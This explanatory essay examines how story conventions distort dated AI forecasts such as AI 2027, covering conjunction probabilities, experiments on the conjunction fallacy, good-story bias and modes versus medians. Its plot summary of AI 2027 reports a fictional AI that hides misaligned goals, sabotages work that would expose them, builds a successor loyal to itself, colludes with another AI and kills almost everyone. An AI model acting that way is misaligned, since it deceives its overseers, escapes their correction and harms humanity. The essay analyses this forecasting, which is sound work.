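# How storytelling conventions shape what AI forecasts say

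## What is a dated AI narrative, and what does a story require of it?

A dated AI narrative is a forecast about artificial intelligence told as a story, with one sequence of events and a month or year for each. The best known is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In it, a fictional American company goes from clumsy software assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Scott Alexander is a blogger. They and their co-authors meant the text as a serious prediction and also wanted people to read it to the end.

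Those aims can conflict. Some events appear in a dated AI narrative because evidence pointed to them, and others because the story needed something to happen at that point. A reader cannot easily tell which are which from the text alone.

### A probability and a sequence of events

Many forecasts about AI are just numbers. A forecaster might give a 30 per cent chance that, by the end of 2030, AI systems can do all the work of a software engineer. She does not need to know which company builds the system, whether a government objects, or what happens in 2031. After 2030, anyone can check whether the forecast came true. If she makes enough forecasts of this kind, they can also check whether the things she called 30 per cent likely happened about 30 per cent of the time.

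A scenario describes one way events could go, step by step. Its author names a company, describes events such as a theft or a committee vote, and gives each event a month, but usually not a probability. Together these details form a conjunction, a claim that several things all happen, which can never be more probable than any one of its parts. If five events each have an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

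A story can give an AI milestone only one date, but a forecast's mode (the most likely year) often differs from its median (the year with half the probability on each side). This is because a milestone can slip by decades but cannot arrive before today. Suppose someone in 2025 gives 2026 a 10 per cent chance, 2027 20 per cent, 2028 15 per cent and 2029 10 per cent, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is 2029.

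### Where the word came from

*Scenario planning*, a short history by SRI, a research institute that helped to formalise the technique, traces it to Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the American military. Kahn was a strategist notorious for arguing that a thermonuclear war was survivable. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), Leo Rosten, a humourist and screenwriter who also did work for RAND, took the word "scenario", a slightly dated Hollywood term for the outline of a proposed film, and applied it to his colleagues' projections.

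Kahn and his successors offered scenarios as plausible stories, not predictions. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls the technique "non-calculative": planners used these stories to explore what they could not compute. Kahn's Hudson Institute was promoting it to corporations from 1969, when many planners had come to think that mathematical forecasts could only extend past trends. Researchers who write scenarios about AI today mostly treat them the same way. *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of generative AI in the news, explicitly aims for plausible scenarios rather than predictions, on the ground that nobody can predict such things.

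Kokotajlo and his co-authors broke with that tradition. They concede that *AI 2027* depicts one of many possible futures, but they also state on its website, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It is therefore fair to judge their story by its accuracy, a standard that Kahn's successors decline for their own stories.

### What the writer has to supply

A story convention is something readers expect of a story, such as a protagonist, causes that link the events, rising conflict, a climax, or an ending. Every story is also told from a viewpoint, which determines what the reader sees and what is left out. A novelist can invent all of this, but a forecaster who writes a story has to supply the same elements, and each one becomes a claim about the future, whether or not there is evidence for it.

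- The protagonist is one company, one AI or one small group for the reader to follow. Someone who forecasts only the date of a capability need not know who gets there first.
- Linked causes mean that each event has to bring on the next, so the writer owes a reason for every step. This is the convention closest to ordinary good analysis, since a forecaster ought to have reasons anyway. But each extra link is one more thing that has to hold.
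- Rising conflict calls for an opponent and for pressure that grows. Two years in which nothing much changes are a perfectly possible future and a hard chapter to write.
- For a climax the writer needs a moment, with a date and particular people in the room, when a choice settles the outcome.
- A probability forecast simply stops at its cut-off date. The writer of a story needs an ending, and where the subject is superintelligence that comes close to describing the fate of humanity.
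- As for viewpoint, the writer has to stand somewhere, in a laboratory or a ministry or a town that has lost its jobs, and everything that happens elsewhere arrives as news.

Researchers who use scenarios as a method explicitly ask for much of what a story requires. According to *Anticipating Impacts*, decision-makers trust a scenario when it has a plausible story with compelling characters. This is advice on getting a scenario taken seriously, and it is closely related to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls good-story bias, the habit of judging futures more plausible when they resemble good stories.

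In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) told GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, that a scenario is a short story with a setting, "characters with particular motivations and goals" and a plot. They wanted a cheap way to estimate how far a law would limit the harms of generative AI in the media. They had GPT-4 write stories of about 300 words set in the United States in 2029, each about one harm, and then rewrite each story as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires firms to disclose AI-made content, were in force.

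In one result, Emily, a journalism graduate in New York, reads an AI-written headline about record low unemployment while her brother cannot find work, and she turns to a college friend who understands algorithms. The harm is that a newsroom AI reports out-of-date facts. That harm would be the same without Emily, her brother or the friend, who appear because the instructions called for characters.

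Barnett and colleagues then asked 234 people to rate 117 such pairs of stories from 1 to 5. With the law in force, average severity fell by 0.38, while plausibility barely changed, from 3.94 to 3.90. The researchers defined a plausible event as one that it is reasonable to conclude may happen. By that definition, a reader can consistently rate two incompatible stories 4 out of 5 for plausibility, even though they can't both have an 80 per cent chance of happening.

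Two years later Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used stories of the same kind to compare a very large number of policy combinations. A language model tuned to human ratings scored the stories. They dropped a combination if its story scored below 3 for plausibility, which happened less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A competently told story seldom fails such a test, at least when that model does the rating.

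In their 2024 instructions, Barnett and colleagues told GPT-4 not to resolve the harm. They also told it not to comment on the harm, since commentary might sway the raters. An ending is therefore optional even for researchers who insist on characters and a plot, so forecasters who include one do so by choice.

### The plot of *AI 2027*

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, pulls ahead by using its AIs to speed up its own research. In February 2027 China, short of chips, steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2, which narrows the company's lead. Agent-3 automates coding in March. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It also has goals that conflict with the company's, and it sabotages work that might expose them. The safety team notices, and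 in October a whistleblower leaks its memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent, the Chinese project, is two months behind. This is the branch point, where a scenario splits into alternative continuations, and the reader chooses between two endings.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, which wins the government's trust and directs a vast build-up of robots. The American and Chinese AIs strike a deal that betrays both countries, and in 2030 the resulting AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

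In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds AIs whose reasoning people can read. These lead to a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. It bargains with China's AI, which is still misaligned (its goals are not those its makers intended). Humanity survives, prospers and heads for space.

Most of the drama falls within the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing humans. In the race ending, this period lasts from March to December 2027.

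### How the authors wrote it

A main source on the writing of AI 2027 is *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview that the podcast AXRP recorded in 2026 and published that August. Lifland, a co-author and a leading competitive forecaster, is candid about the project's weak points. He is also recalling work that began about two years earlier, and in places he says he is trying to remember.

Lifland wrote most of a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined around the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on computing power and security. According to the print edition, Kokotajlo and colleagues began at the present day, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked "what would happen next", and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many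 times. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They wrote the race ending first, and added the slowdown because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

In its drafts, the team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are unscripted role-plays of companies, governments and AIs. It also used comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

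Alexander came in to help with the prose. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel's launch-day interview with him and Kokotajlo, Alexander recalled that the scenario he first read was "a giant, giant spreadsheet". He rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. Lifland told AXRP that Alexander spent far less time on the project than the others but was probably a very large part of its success. The website jokingly credits Alexander with the fun parts of the story and everyone else with the boring parts.

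Alexander described two aims to Patel. The first was to supply the steps between today's chatbots and superintelligence, which he called the "transitional fossils", and so, in fiction-writing terms, to "make it feel earned". This was the easy part, and the hard part was the second aim, which he put as "we also want to be right."

An event in a story feels earned when earlier events have prepared the reader for it. A skilled writer can prepare readers for a false prediction as well as for a true one. Working out those earlier events is still of some use to a forecaster, because a future that nobody can connect to the present step by step may be impossible.

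Writing forwards is evidence against the suspicion that the authors picked a catastrophe and worked back to it. But a taste for good stories may still have influenced which draft they found plausible and kept after discarding many others, since they presumably like a good story as much as their readers do.

Lifland describes the team's selection criteria rather loosely. On the large questions (timing, misalignment, the role of government), the team tried to write what they thought most likely. They then filled in details they knew were improbable. He puts the probability of the specific goals they gave their AI at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

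The team also could not pick the most likely event for each month. Lifland gives the example of a wild development with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chooses the more likely option will never include one, but the chance of at least one over four years is about 77 per cent. So the team tried to keep the story from becoming too normal, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more surprises. They never worked out in detail what they were optimising for, so they had to judge how much strangeness to include.

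The forecasts of computing power for *AI 2027* were made early and used directly in the story. The supplements on timelines and takeoff came later and mostly explain the authors' reasoning, since by then changing a date would have required a great deal of rewriting. The authors say that the chapters up to the end of 2026, which rely heavily on extrapolated trends, are much better grounded than the rest. In November 2025 they added a note to the website clarifying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

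Three other texts by Kokotajlo or his group make useful comparisons:

- *What 2026 Looks Like* (August 2021) is a blog post in which Kokotajlo forecast the next five years of AI; he told Patel that he had deleted its last chapter, on 2027, because the uncertainty had become too great.
- AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant of the *AI 2027* story in which OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, each only a month behind.
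- *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a recommendation, built on what Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China; in the summary by Rodriguez and Cox, superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade.

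## Why can a convincing story be an unlikely forecast?

Adding detail to a story tends to make it more convincing, but it usually also makes the story less likely to come true, because more things have to happen as described. So a writer who keeps adding detail to a story about AI's future, with a date for each event, may be raising readers' confidence in it while lowering its probability.

The claim about probability is mathematical and holds for every story, but the claim about persuasion is about people and needs evidence. Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence since the 1970s, mostly by asking questions about elections, disasters and the Cold War. The experiments on messages about AI are recent and test something slightly different.

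### The arithmetic

A reader can find every step of a story likely and still be right to bet against the whole. If a story makes five claims, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about one in three. With ten such claims, the chance falls to about 11 per cent. If each of the ten has a 90 per cent chance instead, the chance that all are true is about 35 per cent.

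| Chance of each claim, given those before it | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

This calculation does not assume that the events are independent, since each percentage takes the earlier events as given. A strong causal link raises the chance of the next step, so a story with such links is more probable than a series of coincidences. But no link can raise a step's chance above 100 per cent, so adding a step can never make the whole story more probable.

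A story's ending can be much more probable than the path to it. AI could kill almost everyone even without the leaked memo in *AI 2027*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made this point about human extinction in general in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006). He called extinction a disjunctive event, meaning that any one of several causes would be enough. People tend to overestimate the chance that seven independent events, each 90 per cent likely, will all happen, which is about 48 per cent. They also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven independent events will happen when each is only 10 per cent likely, which is about 52 per cent.

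The same reasoning counts against detailed stories in which everything goes well. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who isn't worried about nanotechnological war because a UN commission will develop the technology first and stop it from spreading until there is a defence against every possible attack. The prediction is wrong if any one of those steps fails.

### Experiments on added detail

The best-known experiment concerns a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. They named this error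 the conjunction fallacy and argued that people make it because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda's description fits a feminist but not a bank teller.

In a story about the future, the added detail is often a cause. In April 1982 the same researchers asked 245 students about the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others estimated the chance of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the earthquake and flood together.

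Professionals did no better. That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14 per cent. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. The gap was smaller for a question about a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption. The average was 0.22 per cent for the fall alone and 0.36 per cent for the fall with a dramatic rise in prices.

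Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Perhaps those who got the short version had not thought of Poland, and the long version reminded the others of a real danger. In that case the short version's estimate was too low, and the story helped. The Istanbul figures cannot rule this out, but they do show that experts can give a story a higher probability than its outcome alone, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

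Added detail does not always make a claim more convincing. In another question, a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random. Of 115 students, 58 per cent wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers changed the question so that the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., the share making this error fell to 29 per cent. A clashing detail can even make a claim less convincing. Students thought it improbable that a man bored by music played jazz for a hobby.

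Adding a motive, like adding a cause, can make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. That share was 50 per cent when the finding also said he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police.

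Details persuade when they fit the rest of the story, especially when they explain why something happens. Writers who follow storytelling conventions supply such details. When Alexander set out to make the events of *AI 2027* "feel earned", he was adding the kind of causal links that raised estimates in Istanbul, whether or not they were true.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and they warn that the results do not show how common it is elsewhere. They also found ways to reduce it. They asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. The share fell to 25 per cent among students who estimated the number of men out of 100 instead, and to 11 per cent among students who also first estimated how many of the 100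 were over 55.

Training in statistics protected people less reliably. Even among doctoral students in decision science, 85 per cent made the error about Linda when the two statements appeared in a longer list. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on a version that made the comparison obvious, but 36 per cent still made the error. Readers of a scenario see only the long version, so they have no shorter one to compare it with. The remedy that worked for heart attacks might help here too. A reader of *AI 2027* could imagine 100 futures in which an American company automates its AI research, then estimate how many of them include China stealing the company's model, and how many of those also include a leaked memo.

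### Why a long chain can feel likely

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, suggested that people judge whether something will happen by running a kind of simulation in their heads and seeing how easily it produces that outcome. A written scenario supplies much of this simulation for the reader. It is most convincing when it runs "downhill", so that each event is a normal result of the one before and nothing depends on a strange coincidence.

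They also noticed that a scenario's plausibility seems to depend much more on its weakest step than on how many steps it has. They called this an informal observation and gave no data. If they are right, a story with ten steps, each 90 per cent likely, would feel about 90 per cent likely, when its true probability is 35 per cent. A story with twenty such steps would feel just as likely, though its true probability is 12 per cent.

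They also hypothesised that people who judge the future by scenarios favour outcomes brought about by dramatic events and underestimate slow, incremental change. A second hypothesis was that such people favour an outcome with one plausible path over an outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. In AI forecasts, both habits would make a theft, a leak and a vote easier to believe than a decade of uneven progress in which no single month matters much.

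Kahneman and Tversky did run experiments on the related question of how people imagine a past event going differently. Students read about Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car, and completed the sentence "If only..." as his family might have. Many changed whatever had been unusual that day, such as his route home or the time he left the office. Nobody wrote that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier.

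The students' answers also depended on whose relatives they were answering for. In a version that said more about the teenager, 68 per cent of those answering for his relatives removed him from the scene, mostly by keeping the car keys from him. Only 28 per cent of those answering for Mr Jones's relatives mentioned the teenager at all. If people treat the future in the same way, a reader who wonders how else *AI 2027* might go will first imagine the committee voting differently, because the story is about the committee at that point. A slightly slower rate of progress in every month is just as possible but much less likely to come to mind.

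### Authors and experts

Some of the evidence applies more directly to a scenario's writers than to its readers, because the writers do the imagining themselves and may spend a year on the scenario, while readers spend an hour or two.

Carroll (1978) ran one such experiment before the 1976 American presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. He asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, although the two groups' predictions of the team's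 record did not differ.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this had no effect beyond that of imagining it. This is a problem for anyone who trusts a scenario because its authors worked out a reason for every step, since the authors' confidence may come partly from having pictured the steps. A short exercise with students differs greatly from a year's research with over a hundred outside commenters, so the effect on professional forecasters could be smaller or larger.

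The closest test of experts comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who tracked political experts' predictions over many years. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy, the kind of exercise consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. According to a summary on the economics site Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, as they should when exactly one of the possibilities must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent.

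The Canadian result also makes the Istanbul forecasters harder to defend. Someone who discovers an overlooked route to an outcome has good reason to raise its probability, but must then lower the combined probability of the alternatives by the same amount. Tetlock's experts instead raised the probabilities of all the outcomes. They also raised their probabilities for things that never happened, so the exercise made them less accurate as well as less consistent.

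The experts who suffered most were subject specialists whom Tetlock called foxes, meaning open-minded people who draw on many ideas. Foxes were usually his better forecasters. Hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big theory, dismissed the odder scenarios and so avoided most of the harm. Expertise and an open mind therefore don't protect an author, and may even make it easier to fill a scenario with convincing details.

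Tetlock could see the error because he had asked about every possibility and could add up the answers. Scaling the Canadian estimates down to total 100 per cent would turn a 40 per cent estimate into about 25 per cent. Nobody can check or correct a forecast this way if it consists of one story, or one story with two endings, because it doesn't include probabilities for everything else that might happen.

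*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* found that analysts were prone to "unpacking effects", in which a possibility seems more probable once someone has spelled out its parts. A standard technique for weighing evidence against competing hypotheses did not make them more accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then combining the judgments of several analysts together reduced the average error by 61 per cent.

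### Good-story bias

These experiments all test the effect of adding or imagining details. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, suggested a bias that could operate without them. He argued that if people's sense of which futures are realistic comes from television, films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because those futures seem familiar. On this account, a phrase like "robot uprising" could seem plausible without any detail, because readers have already seen one in films.

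His example of a future that this bias leads people to overlook is humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and with no other civilisation replacing it. He thought this might be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off an invasion of monsters or robots. But it would make a dull film, so hardly anyone has seen it on screen, and people may dismiss it as far-fetched. He recommends giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones.

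Bostrom offered no data for good-story bias, and he described the psychology of risk perception as a messy field. His argument assumes that films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are plausible. The experiments on coherent detail make the argument more believable, since Tversky and Kahneman also concluded that people's judgments favour outcomes that make good stories. However, those experiments did not test whether films and novels are the cause.

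Good-story bias does not justify dismissing catastrophe from AI. Bostrom thought it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate humanity in a conventional war, an idea he described as common in the mass media. But in the same paper he put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth on his list of ways humanity might come to a sudden end. He wrote that correcting for the bias might even raise the estimated total probability of existential disaster, because some of the most likely disasters are hard to make into a story.

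Vivid stories can also draw money towards the wrong precautions. Yudkowsky describes an experiment with business students who were due to travel to Bangkok. On average, they were willing to pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on the flights both ways, and $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, even though the last policy covered the most. A government that has read one detailed AI scenario could make the same mistake and spend more on preventing the particular theft or leak in the story than on defences against many kinds of failure.

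### What messages about AI do to readers

In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia before and after each read one short text about a danger from AI. The text covered biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot, or an AI that designs chemical weapons. Each text came in two versions, one telling the story of an individual victim and one giving statistics on the scale of the problem.

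Every text raised concern, and the versions about an individual raised slightly more (a difference of 0.06 on the researchers' measure, p = 0.016). The researchers attribute this to vividness, because readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid and the difference disappeared once they controlled for vividness. (One figure caption in their post reverses the vividness result.) The most compelling text, about a single victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI, was also the only one about a hypothetical future. The others drew on news reports.

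These results are about concern, and a person can become more concerned about something without thinking it any more likely. A vivid account of a nerve agent may make a reader care more about a risk they had already put at 1 per cent. That would be reasonable, but raising the estimate to 5 per cent because the victim had a name would be an error. Ward and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, so their experiment cannot show which of these happened.

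Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). One group read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, another read 2030, and a third read 2060. A control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, said how worried they were, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and limits on automation.

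The dates barely changed people's estimates of when jobs would disappear or their support for government action. Worry rose a little. In its account of the study, the university first attributes this rise to the shorter timelines, but later says that only the 2060 text had a significant effect. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable than 2026.

That is some evidence against the idea that people absorb whatever date they read. But the texts in the survey were plain forecasts, with no characters and no chain of events, so the survey shows only that a date by itself has little effect. To test dated AI narratives, researchers could give some people the story and others a bare list of the same claims, then ask both groups for the probability of the ending and of its alternatives. If those who read the story gave the ending a higher probability, and their figures added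 up to more than 100 per cent, they would be making the same mistake as Tetlock's experts.

### Comparing a story with its rivals

Defenders of scenarios have a good reply to the arithmetic. Every specific future is improbable, including the one that will happen. A full account of the next four years, written afterwards, would contain thousands of details, and nobody could have given that combination more than a tiny probability in advance. It is therefore unfair to fault a detailed story for being less likely than a vague statement. The story should be compared with others that are just as detailed, and Lifland, too, considers how plausible a scenario is for its level of detail.

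Tversky and Kahneman give part of the reasoning behind this reply. A forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 per cent can be more useful than one that puts it between 3 and 12, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. Forecasters have to trade probability against information, and a scenario gives up a lot of probability to gain a lot of information. Tversky and Kahneman did not think this trade-off excused the conjunction fallacy, because people also commit it when they give numerical estimates or choose between bets, where only probability should matter.

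Comparing stories with the same number of steps can show which is more likely. A story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely, has an 11 per cent chance of coming true, while a rival with ten steps, each 70 per cent likely, has about a 3 per cent chance. Both will probably turn out wrong, but the first is almost four times as likely as the second. So the exact sequence of events in *AI 2027* was always very unlikely, but that is not a criticism of it.

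The most likely story can still be very unlikely. Suppose one scenario is four times as probable as each of 100 equally detailed rivals, and exactly one of the 101 will happen. Its probability is 4 in 104, or just under 4 per cent. A government deciding how much to spend on guarding against a danger needs to know that probability as well as how the scenarios rank.

Comparing a scenario with its alternatives is also hard because usually nobody has written the alternatives. A scenario in which progress is uneven and no crisis arrives would need as much work as *AI 2027* before a reader could compare the two fairly, and few people would want to write or read it. Even if both existed, a reader who compared them intuitively would probably favour the one whose events follow more neatly from each other.

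Most readers want to know how likely a scenario's ending is, and to find out they would have to add up the probabilities of all the stories that end the same way. If AI takes control in 40 of the 101 futures, the probability of that outcome is the sum of those 40 probabilities. That sum could be high even if the best-known of the 40 stories is wrong in almost every detail. It could also be low when that story is the most convincing of them.

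## How does a single storyline distort dates and pace?

Someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive at any time between next year and 2060 can draw that belief as a probability curve, but to write a story about it, they have to pick a month and make the events before and after it unfold at a believable speed. They can easily pick a date earlier than the one they expect and include too few surprises in the years leading up to it.

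### Where the year 2027 came from

When Lifland began the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. The authors define AGI as AI that beats top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Lifland explained Kokotajlo's reasons to AXRP. Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on such tasks might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark on which AI would still fall short of the top score after 2027 if the trend continued.

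Lifland's median that month was 2038, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists both men's past forecasts. He was therefore writing a story set eleven years earlier than he expected. Forecasters who disagree can publish both numbers or average them, but people writing a story together have to settle on one date. This team's date was close to the lead author's median.

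| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing. The story stayed in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that was the single most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change", Alexander wrote in his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*. The post's subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland told AXRP that making the takeoff twice as fast or slow would also have taken a lot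 of work. He said the figures for computing power were much easier to adjust late in the process because little else in the story depended on them.

The rest of the story depends on the date, so changing it means rewriting later events. Moving the leaked memo and the committee's vote from autumn 2027 to autumn 2028 would have put the crisis in the last weeks of an American presidential campaign, which the officials on the committee could hardly have ignored. Both countries would also have had another year to build data centres, which could have changed how far behind China was and whether it still needed to steal a model.

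The pace is just as hard to change. During 2027, the AIs in the story go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. *AI 2027* describes this pace as roughly its authors' median guess, but says it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster, so the change could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. At the slow end, the October crisis would come around the end of 2030, two years after the 2028 presidential election.

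### The most likely year is an early one

Alexander suggested in his launch post that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20 per cent chance that events would move at least that quickly. On the same day Kokotajlo told Patel that the scenario was trying to be "sort of like our median guess". Kokotajlo was talking about the speed of progress, and the website makes a similar claim about it, but a reader who saw both remarks could easily have been confused.

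It may seem odd that 2027 could be the most likely year and still have only a 20 per cent chance of being late enough. The explanation is that the forecast is skewed. Suppose that the wait for AGI follows a lognormal distribution, a standard curve for quantities that can't fall below zero but can be very large. Let the median be 5 years. A second number, sigma, sets the spread, and if it is 0.8, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 2.2 and 11 years. Then:

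- the mode is 5 × e^(−0.8²), or about 2.6 years;
- the mean, which is the average wait weighted by probability, is 5 × e^(0.8²/2), or about 6.9 years.

Counting from April 2025, the mode falls in late 2027, the median in spring 2030 and the mean in early 2032. The chance that AGI has arrived by the mode is 21 per cent, very close to Alexander's figure. The most likely twelve months contain only about 14 per cent of the probability, and there is a 19 per cent chance that AGI takes more than ten years. These numbers are only an illustration, and Kokotajlo's forecast was less skewed, since its mode and median were about a year apart at publication.

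The mode also depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. The table keeps the median at 5 years and changes only the spread.

| Sigma | Mode | Mean | Chance of arrival by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.3 years | 5.4 years | 34% |
| 0.8 | 2.6 years | 6.9 years | 21% |
| 1.2 | 1.2 years | 10.3 years | 12% |

Writers who always set their stories at the mode would therefore have to choose earlier dates as they became less certain. A story written in April 2025 would take place in mid-2029 with the smallest spread in the table and in mid-2026 with the largest, even though the writer would assign the same probability in both cases to AGI being more than five years away.

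Real forecasts have had this shape. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms pointed to graphs from Metaculus and Manifold, two sites where many people forecast the same question. Both peaked in 2027 or at its very end, and both had a median in 2031. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of superintelligence.)

There is still a reasonable case for using the mode, because it is the single year most likely to be right. It can also be easier for co-authors to agree on. According to Lifland, everyone on the team thought 2027 was one of the most likely years or close to it, even though his own median at publication was 2031.

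But readers tend to assume that a story is set when its authors expect the events to happen. Lifland told AXRP that the title helped draw more attention to the date than the team had anticipated, and that some people were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the authors' median. The authors added a note about modes and medians in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

The confusion continued. In January 2026, AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, had compared the team's old mode with a newer prediction based on medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Measuring from 2027, the year in the title, would overstate that change by a year. The team admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

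### Why medians don't make a plot

A story can present a sequence of events that its author doesn't expect, even if every milestone falls on its median date.

Lifland told AXRP that his median dates were about 2032 for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers and 2035 for AGI. A story using those dates would put three years between the two, but his median for the gap was about 1.25 years. He explained that this mismatch arises when a forecaster adds two waits that could each be very long.

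Suppose, for example, that the first milestone will take 1, 5 or 15 years and the second will take a further 1, 2 or 10. If the three options for each wait are equally likely and the two waits are independent, there are nine equally likely totals: 2, 3, 6, 7, 11, 15, 16, 17 and 25 years. The median date is year 5 for the first milestone and year 11 for the second. These dates are 6 years apart, although the median wait between the milestones is only 2 years, because a long delay at either stage is enough to make the second milestone late.

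No single storyline can match all three of Lifland's medians, which are 2032 for programmers losing their jobs, 2035 for AGI, and 1.25 years for the gap between them. Using both dates makes the takeoff slower than he expects. Adding the gap to 2032 puts AGI in 2033, about two years before his median. Subtracting it from 2035 delays the job losses until late 2033.

The two waits are also connected. Lifland thinks that if AI automates coding soon, the rest of the takeoff will probably be quick too, because early automation would suggest that each advance takes less computing power and fewer new ideas than it might have. A story that starts early should therefore have a faster takeoff than one that starts late. If a writer combined an early start with the median pace for all possible takeoffs, the second half of the story would be too slow. Moving the story to a later year would mean changing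 the pace as well as the dates, which helps explain why the authors found it such hard work.

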